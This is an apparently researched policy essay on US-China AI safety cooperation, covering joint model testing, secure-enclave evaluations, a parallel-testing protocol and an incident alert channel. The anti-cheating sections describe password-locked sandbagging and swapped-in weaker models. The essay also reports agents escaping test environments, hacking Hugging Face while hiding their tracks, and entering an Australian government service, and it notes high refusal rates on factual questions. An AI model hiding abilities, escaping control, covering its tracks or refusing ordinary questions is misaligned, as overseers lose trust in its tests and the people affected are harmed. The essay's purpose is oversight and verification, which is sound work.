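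OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in June and early July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared the results with results from four of its own models. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have blocked the tests.

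The Claude models were as good as or slightly better than OpenAI's best models at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although in one test Claude matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while the two OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up.

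One of the tests had a bias that would also affect testing by governments. People had developed its prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Such prompts exploit the weaknesses of the model they were written for and may miss those of another. An American institute that tested a Chinese model with attacks developed on Claude could easily conclude that the Chinese model was safer than it is.

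Although the exercise covered only models already on sale, OpenAI and Anthropic failed to agree on a formal version in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The contract would have been legally binding and given each company access through an interface to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each promised not to keep the other's data.

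OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to test each other's AI reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Ehsan speculates that they may have worried about distillation, or about lawsuits if one of them released a model after a rival had warned it in writing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. A Chinese institute should expect a much harder negotiation, since even two American companies under the same courts couldn't settle terms for testing public models.

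### Secure rooms and protected hardware

Supervised queries expose the questions to the developer. The simplest way to avoid this is to run the test in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection. The developer installs the model, the tester loads the questions and marks the answers on the spot, and both sides watch a technician destroy the drives. The US nuclear weapons agency already tests Claude in a classified setting, but the agency and Anthropic are not adversaries. Rivals would have to worry about a hidden recorder, and whoever owned the building would have the best chance of planting one.

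A secure enclave is a rough equivalent of the locked room inside a computer. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds in secret numbers, which the chip uses to sign a statement of exactly what software is running. This signed statement is an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how a developer and a tester can use an enclave:

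1. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. This lets that party switch the enclave off, but not look inside.
2. Each asks for an attestation and checks that it matches the software they agreed on. Each request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
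4. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if software confirms that those passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose. It then shuts down.

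OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, used related methods to let researchers study social media platforms, starting with Dailymotion in 2023, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). In 2024 it rehearsed an AI test with Anthropic and UK AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving the code. The rehearsal did not hide the model's architecture, which a developer would want to protect if it were secret.

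The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested it with unused prompts from the industry benchmark AILuminate, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts on content harmful in Singapore. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) acknowledge in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that testers had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log their questions. The technical report contains no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about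 Gemini's safety.

The pilot also fell short of the method's design. An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude against its users, and in this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code. Outsiders also couldn't check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it exactly. The model ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 rehearsal that the timing of traffic between chips could leak information about a model.

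For the United States and China, the biggest difficulty is who makes the hardware. Nvidia and Intel, which made the chips in the 2026 pilot, are both American, as is Google. A Chinese institute would have to trust that none of these companies would help the NSA read its test questions. An American developer would be unlikely to put its weights in a Chinese-made enclave instead. This problem didn't arise in either pilot because all the parties were willing to use American technology. A Chinese institute could still take part if it brought only questions whose disclosure it could accept.

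#### The problem with secret questions

A developer that can't see the test questions also has no log that might reveal an attack. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI decrypted the answers and marked them itself. If a Chinese institute had the same arrangement for an unreleased model that was good at hacking, it could use the model to search real software for flaws without the developer noticing. It could also keep the answers for distillation.

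The safer version marks the answers inside the enclave and releases only a score. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a British pilot that worked on a similar principle. An enclave added up figures from two sites without showing either site the other's raw numbers. It also added a little random noise to each total and hid any result below five. Noise of the same size would typically change the reported number of tasks a model solved by about one, making it hard to tell whether the model had solved any particular task.

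Releasing only a score makes the test less reliable. Automated graders make mistakes, as the testing network's exercises showed, and testers can't correct those mistakes without reading the transcripts. Governments that test together would have to choose between a more accurate test and revealing less information. For an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills, revealing less is probably the better choice.

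Enclave testing is therefore past the laboratory stage but not ready for the most sensitive models. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a research agreement between the American testing centre and OpenMined that covers tests where the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. Britain has a research programme on protecting model weights without making AI systems slow or unreliable, which the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* calls a new technical challenge. In October 2026, UK AISI was still making its own test environment more secure.

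### A neutral host

A third country could provide the room and the machines. Singapore is a plausible choice, because its institute has helped lead the network's joint exercises and has now used an enclave to run tests. American and Chinese developers would send encrypted weights to Singapore, and the institutes would send encrypted questions. Singaporean staff would check the attestations, start the tests and give each government the results it was entitled to.

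The host's nationality matters because the host physically controls the machines, even though the enclave is meant to hide the weights and the test questions from it. Attackers have broken earlier secure chips by causing faults in them or by inferring secrets from clues such as timing, and someone alone with the machine could try this for weeks. A neutral host would have less reason to try than either rival, and could also settle arguments about whether a test had failed for technical reasons.

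However, the host would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, who might need to recruit only one technician. It could reduce the danger by holding one model at a time and erasing it after each test. Singapore does a lot of business with both the United States and China, so each might suspect the other of putting pressure on it. An American developer might need an export licence to send its weights there. No public record shows any country hosting tests of unreleased models for both Washington and Beijing. Singapore's part in the 2026 pilot took place on Google's cloud.

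### Parallel testing: a worked example

In parallel testing, each state tests its own models at home under a common protocol and tells the other only the final result. This resembles the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged little more than one number. But in 1988 the visiting teams took the measurement themselves, whereas in parallel testing each side has to check a measurement the other side made.

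Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab want to know whether the other country's newest model can break into simulated corporate networks. They agree that a model crosses the threshold if it solves at least half of the tasks. They seal the tasks with cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing one comma in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file.

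1. Each institute writes 200 tasks, adds a long random number to each, and sends the other the 200 fingerprints. The random numbers stop the other side from guessing a task and checking the guess against its fingerprint.
2. Each sends the fingerprint of the weights it will test. From now on, neither can change its tasks or its weights without the other being able to tell.
3. They draw 50 tasks from each set at random. To keep the draw fair, each institute picks a secret number and sends its fingerprint. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the draw.
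4. They exchange the 100 chosen tasks and check them against the fingerprints. The other 300 stay sealed for later rounds.
5. Each runs the 100 tasks on its own model within 48 hours, using the same tools and number of attempts. It keeps the transcripts but sends the other side their fingerprints.
6. They exchange verdicts at the same moment.

If the American model solves 71 tasks and the Chinese model 62, each institute learns that the other's model has crossed the threshold, but not its score. Each also learns the 50 tasks that the other side wrote, so the institutes should leave out any task that contains a real unpatched flaw or a secret elicitation method.

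A verdict can be wrong by chance. A model that solves 45% of such tasks in the long run has about an 18% chance of solving 50 or more out of 100 and wrongly crossing the threshold. With 400 tasks, that chance falls to about 2.5%, but testing would use up every sealed task in one round.

Repeated verdicts can also reveal a model's score. Seven yes-or-no answers at well-chosen thresholds are enough to work out an exact score between 0 and 100, so the institutes need to limit the number of comparisons. They could instead put both scores into an enclave that reports only whether at least one model has crossed the threshold. Trask and colleagues describe a similar calculation for two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. But if the enclave answered yes, an institute whose own model had not crossed the threshold would know that the other institute's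 model had.

#### Substituting a weaker model

An institute could fingerprint an older or smaller model and present it as the newest one. All the fingerprints would match because the swap was made before the test. If the developer later publishes the real model's weights, anyone can calculate their fingerprint and expose the swap. This check suits China's leading models well because many of them are open-weight. The developer would have to publish the weights in the agreed file format and explain any further training, since changing the format or training the model further alters the fingerprint.

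Closed models need an attestation from the service that customers use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. The other side could compare that list with the fingerprint from the test. This check is not possible for a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

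A dishonest institute might also fingerprint the right model but falsify the results. A neutral host could catch this by rerunning a sample of the tests in an enclave. If the institute had falsified 10 of 100 results, 20 random reruns would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the host would have to repeat any suspicious task several times before accusing the institute.

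A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the host. It proves mathematically that the fingerprinted weights produced a particular answer, and reveals nothing else about them. Producing one takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is poorly suited to long tests of large models.

#### Training on the tasks

A developer can't train on the other side's tasks, because it has to freeze its model's weights before it sees those tasks. But each institute knows its own 200 tasks from the start, so Shanghai AI Lab could train its model to fail those.

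As with held-back questions, comparing the scores on the two sets would expose this. If the Chinese model solved 25 of the 50 American tasks but only 10 of the 50 Chinese ones, the gap would be more than three times the standard error, too large to explain by chance. The Chinese tasks might be harder, but the American model's scores on the same two sets would help show whether they were.

Someone would have to see all those scores to compare them, but the institutes agreed to exchange only verdicts. An enclave could make the comparison and report only whether the result looked suspicious. A simpler solution is to base each model's verdict only on the tasks the other country wrote. That halves the number of useful tasks and makes the verdict less reliable, but it removes most of the incentive to cheat this way.

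#### Hiding an ability

Cryptography can establish which model was tested, but not whether it performed as well as it could. A developer could train a model to do badly at hacking unless the prompt contains a secret password. The weights would be genuine, the fingerprints would match, and an enclave would correctly attest that the right model had run, but the test would still understate the model's hacking ability.

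Testers have to look for this kind of cheating in the model's behaviour. They should be suspicious of a model that programs very well but fails easy hacking tasks, or one that solves hard tasks and misses simple ones. A better check is to retrain a copy briefly on a few examples of hacking, because a hidden skill usually comes back much faster than a new one develops. The other side's testers would need to do this themselves, or at least choose the examples, which they could do in an enclave at a neutral host. Pure parallel testing gives them no access, so it offers almost no protection against hidden abilities.

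#### Honest mistakes

Even institutes that trust each other can get different scores from the same model, as Singapore and the United States did on school mathematics. If they had told each other only whether the model passed a 95% threshold, they would have reported opposite results and had no way to find out why.

CAISSI and Shanghai AI Lab could look for such differences in a practice round. Both would test the same open-weight model on public tasks and exchange everything, including transcripts, until their scores agreed, and only then begin the sealed round. The practice round would reveal very little that either side needs to protect, and it would be useful even if the sealed round never took place.

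### What still gets out

Weights are the easiest thing to protect, because none of these arrangements requires a rival to hold them in readable form. Distillation is harder to prevent, but query quotas limit it, and a test that releases only a score gives the tester no model outputs to train on. Quotas do little to stop a tester from using the model to find software flaws. A developer worried about that would have to insist on fixed tasks, marked where the tester can't see the model's answers.

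None of these methods can hide that a capability exists, because finding that out is the purpose of the test. Beijing would also infer a capability if the United States reported verdicts on five models in a row and then declined to report on the sixth. Requiring both sides to test every model above a certain size on fixed dates would at least stop the timing of a test from being a clue.

The two governments can control how much a verdict reveals by choosing what to test. A rival would learn little it could use from whether a model crosses a high threshold for a danger both governments already know about, such as help with making a pathogen. But testing whether a model can break a widely used cipher would be a mistake even if only the verdict got out, because a positive result would prompt the other side to look for the weakness.

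## Warning each other about serious AI incidents

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to an incident channel, through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. This is more modest than joint testing of AI models, which they have not agreed to. The government sending a warning doesn't have to give access to a model or hand over a test, which removes much of the security objection. But a warning has to contain some information to be useful, and neither government has said publicly what the warnings would contain.

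### How the two governments got there

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Specialists who assessed the summit for DigiChina's *Forum* were uncertain how promising its new channels were. Asia Times (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the two governments were planning official AI talks.

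At a meeting in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that their countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, though Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

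It accepted within the week. After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's statement and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept "AI". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new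 AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither leader offered much more than talk. Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Three days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said it would keep talking to Washington but that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, Xinhua reported. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

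Bessent described the plan again in a speech on 10 November, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. He expected the dialogue to cover testing practice, human control and a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

#### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing November session

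Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one interview, he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also as covering only major military operations. A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably break the broader rule but not the narrower one.

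The agreement is still somewhat relevant to the incident channel. If a person must approve a major military response to a cyberattack, that person could wait for an explanation. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in 2024 human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence of anything beyond the military point, since BigGo is a news aggregator and doesn't specify the guardrails. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide rules, a position that would be compatible with a small bilateral agreement.

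It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. No public report describes a separate meeting of specialists. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are expected to discuss tariffs and the trade truce. Neither government has promised to publish rules for the channel by then.

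### How an incident channel works

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was at first a teleprinter link. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. In 1988 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notifications in agreed formats so that nobody has to decide in the moment what to reveal. Under an agreement from the same year, each country notifies the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile and gives the date, launch area and impact area.

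An AI channel would need similar preparation. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, lists designated contact points, emergency communication procedures and a way to classify incidents. Sun argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities.

Contact points need staff around the clock, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington and one capital's working day is the other's night. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five full-time employees, who each work about 40. The staff also need authority to pass on a warning without waiting for a minister to approve it.

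Severity levels tell those staff how fast to act. Nuclear regulators use a scale from 1 to 7 to describe accidents. AI officials could begin with something simpler, such as this invented scheme:

| Level | Example | First message | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent leaves its test environment but reaches no foreign system | None required | Summary at the next regular meeting |
| 2 | An agent enters a system in the other country, and its developer has stopped it | Within 24 hours | Written account within 30 days |
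| 3 | Harm in the other country is continuing, or the activity could pass for a state attack | Within one hour | Update every six hours until it ends |

The time limits have to start when the government learns of the incident, because it can't report it before then. The recipient should also have a deadline, perhaps 15 minutes, for confirming receipt of the message. Confirming receipt is much easier than agreeing with the message or replying to it, so an official could do it before the leadership had settled on a position.

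### What remains unannounced

The most important gap is that neither government has said which incidents qualify for a warning, as Berkowitz pointed out in September and EconoTimes repeated in November. Bessent's descriptions differ on whether the test is how much harm an incident might do or where the model came from. In New York he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but in his November speech he spoke of incidents involving a country's own models.

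The difference matters most for open-weight models. For example, a criminal gang in a third country could download a Chinese model, strip out its safeguards and use it to attack American hospitals. Under the November wording, China would send the alert, but the Chinese developer would have no logs of the gang's activity and might learn of the attack from the news. The government whose citizens are under attack would usually know first, so the rules should let either side make first contact.

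Setting the threshold too low would make the useful alerts hard to find. Suppose American developers record 2,000 cases a year of agents doing something they shouldn't, and ten of these matter to China. A screening rule that catches 90% of the ten but also flags 2% of the others would send Beijing about 49 alerts, only nine of which matter. A stricter rule that catches 60% and flags 0.1% of the others would send about eight alerts, six of which matter. But it would miss four of the ten, and one of those might be the kind of incident the governments built the channel for.

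It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but a finance ministry would be an unusual choice to handle emergencies involving rogue software. The State Department already runs the centre that exchanges nuclear notifications, and CAISI has more technical knowledge but little money. China has no obvious counterpart either, since it divides responsibility for AI among several ministries. Whichever body Beijing chose, American officials would have to write their alerts assuming that Chinese intelligence could read them.

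In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. An accident could therefore look like an attack, and the channel would be most valuable in that situation.

### What an alert would give away

Suppose an American developer is testing a group of agents that run on an unreleased model. Several agents escape the test environment through an unknown flaw in remote-access software and break into a Chinese port's network, apparently in search of more computing power. The developer shuts the agents down, but programs they left behind are still running on the port's computers. Chinese security staff can see an intrusion from American IP addresses into a facility that their navy also uses.

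Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that the incident was an accident, and Beijing would want to remove the programs. The two governments can achieve most of that without exchanging secrets.

| Information | Safe to send at once? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Start time and whether the activity continues | Yes | Very little |
| That an AI agent acted without government orders | Yes | That such an accident is possible |
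| Which Chinese networks it reached | Yes, if it comes from the developer's logs | American surveillance, if it comes from intelligence |
| Internet addresses and file fingerprints of the leftover programs | Usually | Some of the agents' tools |
| The model's name and test scores | No | How capable an unreleased model is |
| The flaw in the remote-access software | Not before a patch exists | A way into every other customer's network |
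| How the agents escaped | No | A weakness in the developer's own defences |
| Prompts and full transcripts | No | Elicitation methods and working attacks |

The source of a fact can be more sensitive than the fact itself. The port already knows it has an intruder, so telling Beijing which network is affected reveals little. But if the developer's logs showed only two affected computers and the alert listed five, Chinese intelligence would ask how Washington knew about the other three.

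The software flaw is the hardest detail to withhold, because the port can't be sure of keeping the agents' programs out until someone fixes it. Instead of disclosing it, Washington could recommend that the port disconnect all remote access for two days, which would be expensive but would avoid naming the faulty product. The software's maker should get the full details, although under China's reporting rules MIIT might then have them within two days.

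A minimum useful message could fit on one page:

1. A reference number, the time of sending, and whether this is a drill.
2. The severity level, and whether the activity is continuing.
3. A plain description, such as "an AI agent is operating outside its developer's control".
4. A statement that the government did not order or approve the activity.
5. The time the activity began and the time the government learned of it.
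6. The affected networks in the recipient's country, as far as the developer knows.
7. File fingerprints and addresses to block.
8. What the sender has done, and what it asks the recipient to do or avoid doing.
9. The time of the next update and a number to call.

Such a message would almost certainly tell China something new, so the case for sending it depends on the harm being small. That requires leaving out the lower half of the table. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, likewise suggests starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details.

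Even a careful message would reveal to Beijing that an American model could escape from a test environment and break into a port, which is roughly what Beijing would learn from the verdict of a dangerous-capability evaluation. But the port's own computers hold much of the evidence, so silence wouldn't protect the secret for long. If an escaped agent never left American networks, an alert would reveal a capability that China had no other way to discover and give China little to act on. That is a good reason to leave such cases to a regular summary or out of the channel altogether.

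Officials are more likely to say too much during follow-up. Once Beijing knows about the port, it will ask how the agents got in, which model was involved and whether it can happen again. A victim could reasonably ask these questions, but an intelligence officer would ask them too. The duty officer should have a fixed list of questions to answer without approval, much as the American weapons laboratories had fixed topics for their meetings with Chinese scientists in the 1990s.

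Warning another government about a misused model is less likely to expose its developer's secrets. If criminals attacked the port with a model that anyone can buy, Washington would have no unreleased capability to protect and could say which model they used. The sensitive details would be about the investigation, such as how the developer identified the criminals and whether the police were still watching them.

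### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months before the governments agreed on the channel, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data, according to Lim and Kok. The agents also tried to cover their tracks, according to a Straits Times headline on the investigations.

This would clearly have been an incident for Washington to report under Bessent's November wording, since it was serious and involved an American model. It is less clear whether it would have qualified under his September wording, because a break-in at a private software platform isn't necessarily a national security event. A duty officer in July would have needed a written threshold to decide whether to report it.

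China did have a practical interest in being warned, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories publish their weights on Hugging Face, and companies around the world download them. After a prompt alert, those laboratories could have checked for tampering quickly by comparing the fingerprints of their published files with the originals. But Hugging Face could have warned its users directly, and probably faster than a message could pass through two governments. The channel would not have prevented the attack either, and if the agents hid their tracks well, it could not have carried a warning until someone noticed them.

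The channel would have mattered more if the agents had also entered Chinese networks. Beijing could then have mistaken 700 coordinated intruders for an American military operation, and an official statement through the channel would have been more convincing than a company's blog post. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agents entered Chinese networks, so the Hugging Face attack only modestly supports the case for the channel.

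Another OpenAI incident is closer to the kind the channel is meant to handle. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's database instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's claim that it was an accident.

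### Calls that nobody answered

The main problem with direct lines between the United States and China has been getting someone to answer. The two countries set up a link between their presidents in 1998. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts the following year, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, American diplomats again spent hours trying to reach someone in authority.

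The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers. The equipment worked, but Beijing refused the call as a sign of displeasure. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

The precedent closest in subject is a hotline on cybercrime that Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to set up in 2015. It was part of regular talks that lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened. An AI channel that depends on wider talks could lapse in the same way. The risk is greater because the AI talks are tied to trade negotiations, in which each side sometimes suspends meetings to pressure the other.

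The channel could still be useful despite these failures. A Chinese official has more reason to read an alert about a rogue agent than to take a call apologizing for a bombing, because the alert contains information that helps China protect its own computers. A written message also reaches the recipient even if nobody is willing to speak. Regular use would help further. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking. A monthly test message would at least show whether anyone was monitoring the channel.

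### False alerts and alerts with a purpose

A government could use the channel to lie. It might deliberately attack a rival and then blame an escaped AI agent, hoping to delay a response. The recipient couldn't check the claim in the first few hours, but it could consider how often a liar would send such a message.

Suppose Chinese officials find the intrusion at the port and think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80% of accidents and to fake one after 20% of deliberate attacks. When an alert arrives, the probability of an accident rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. That is high enough to justify asking for evidence before retaliating, but not to stop defending the port. If the officials thought Washington was just as likely to send an alert after an attack as after an accident, the probability would stay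 at 30%.

Follow-up therefore matters for honest senders too. A government that later supplies logs matching the victim's own records makes its next alert more believable, while recipients will eventually stop believing alerts from a government that never provides any evidence.

Beijing might also use an alert as a probe, reporting an attack by an American agent to see whether Washington confirmed it, how fast it found out and what it already knew. Washington could probe Beijing in the same way. The safest first reply is a standard acknowledgement with a time for the next message, which commits the recipient to nothing.

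Some alerts will also sound like accusations. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. If most American messages reported crimes committed with Chinese open-weight models, Beijing might conclude that the channel was meant to build a case for further restrictions. The United States has sent an accusatory warning over a crisis line before. In October 2016 it used the nuclear risk centres to warn Moscow about election interference, three years after the two countries had agreed to use them for cyber incidents.

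### The missing companies and the Paris Call

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was within easy reach but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as another gap. Private companies run the models, so they will usually learn of an accident first. American officials had intended before the September talks to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, but the announced agreement mentions only governments.

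The delays could add up. Suppose a developer takes six hours to understand what its agents have done and another 12 to consult its lawyers and tell Washington. American officials then take four hours to approve a message, and Chinese officials take eight to reach the right engineer at the port. The port gets its warning after 30 hours, when the agents could have finished their attack and the warning might help only with the repairs. A perfect line between the two governments could save at most the four hours in Washington and part of the eight in China.

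A duty on developers to inform their own government within a few hours would therefore save more time than a faster communication channel with Beijing. OpenAI has at least accepted the general idea, calling in September for infrastructure operators and governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A company might still hesitate to report an embarrassing accident if its government would then tell the home country of its main competitors.

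Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

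| | US-China incident channel | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | The two leading AI powers | Six countries, without either power |
| AI companies | None announced | Ten, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Threshold for an alert | Not public | No common risk limits |
| Deadline for an alert | "Prompt", in Bessent's description | None |

The two arrangements could work together. If an OpenAI agent escaped, the company's promise under the Call would give it a reason to alert the other signatories, while Washington alerted Beijing through the official channel. The companies would need to coordinate the timing, since Beijing could hear the news through Paris or Ottawa before it received the official message and its assurance that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. The Call also has no deadlines, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still tell everyone too late for them to protect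 their networks.

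## Shared research, standards and testing practice

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Rivals could also share research, standards and testing practice that make incidents less likely. Little of this sharing requires access to a model, but some of it could still help an army or an AI developer.

### Four risks in four areas of work

Bucknall and colleagues made the most detailed public attempt to separate the safer topics from the riskier ones. They count two kinds of activity as cooperation. In coordination, countries pursue a common goal separately, as the signatories of the Seoul summit's ministerial statement promised to do. In collaboration they do the work together, as the American and British institutes did when they tested o1. Either kind could create four risks:

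1. **It could advance the global frontier.** The work might make AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. **It could help a rival more than oneself.** A country that is behind might gain more from the same knowledge, or from the people and equipment it meets along the way.
3. **It could expose other sensitive information.** To estimate how much damage an AI model could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses.
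4. **It could give someone a chance to do harm.** A partner might hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues examine how these risks apply to four areas: verification (checking that another party's claims about its AI systems are true), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (the software and computing power that safety researchers use) and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how safely they behave).

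| | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims about a system and doesn't improve the system | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: some methods require details of chips or data centres | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
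| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can stick to what all partners know | Minimal: they can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have used standards for their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also speed up ordinary AI development | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own models, but partners might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
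| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: elicitation can improve models, but much less than work aimed at improving them | Minimal to moderate: a rival learns how to get more out of a model | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: sharing a benchmark is fairly safe, giving access to a model less so |

Verification is well suited to joint work because it checks a claim that a developer has already made. Confirming that a model was trained on a particular dataset reveals much less than finding out what it was trained on. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft fly overhead with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The treaty's record is mixed, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 after long disputes over restricted flights. The main technical danger is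 that a partner who helps to design a check could build in a way to cheat it. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

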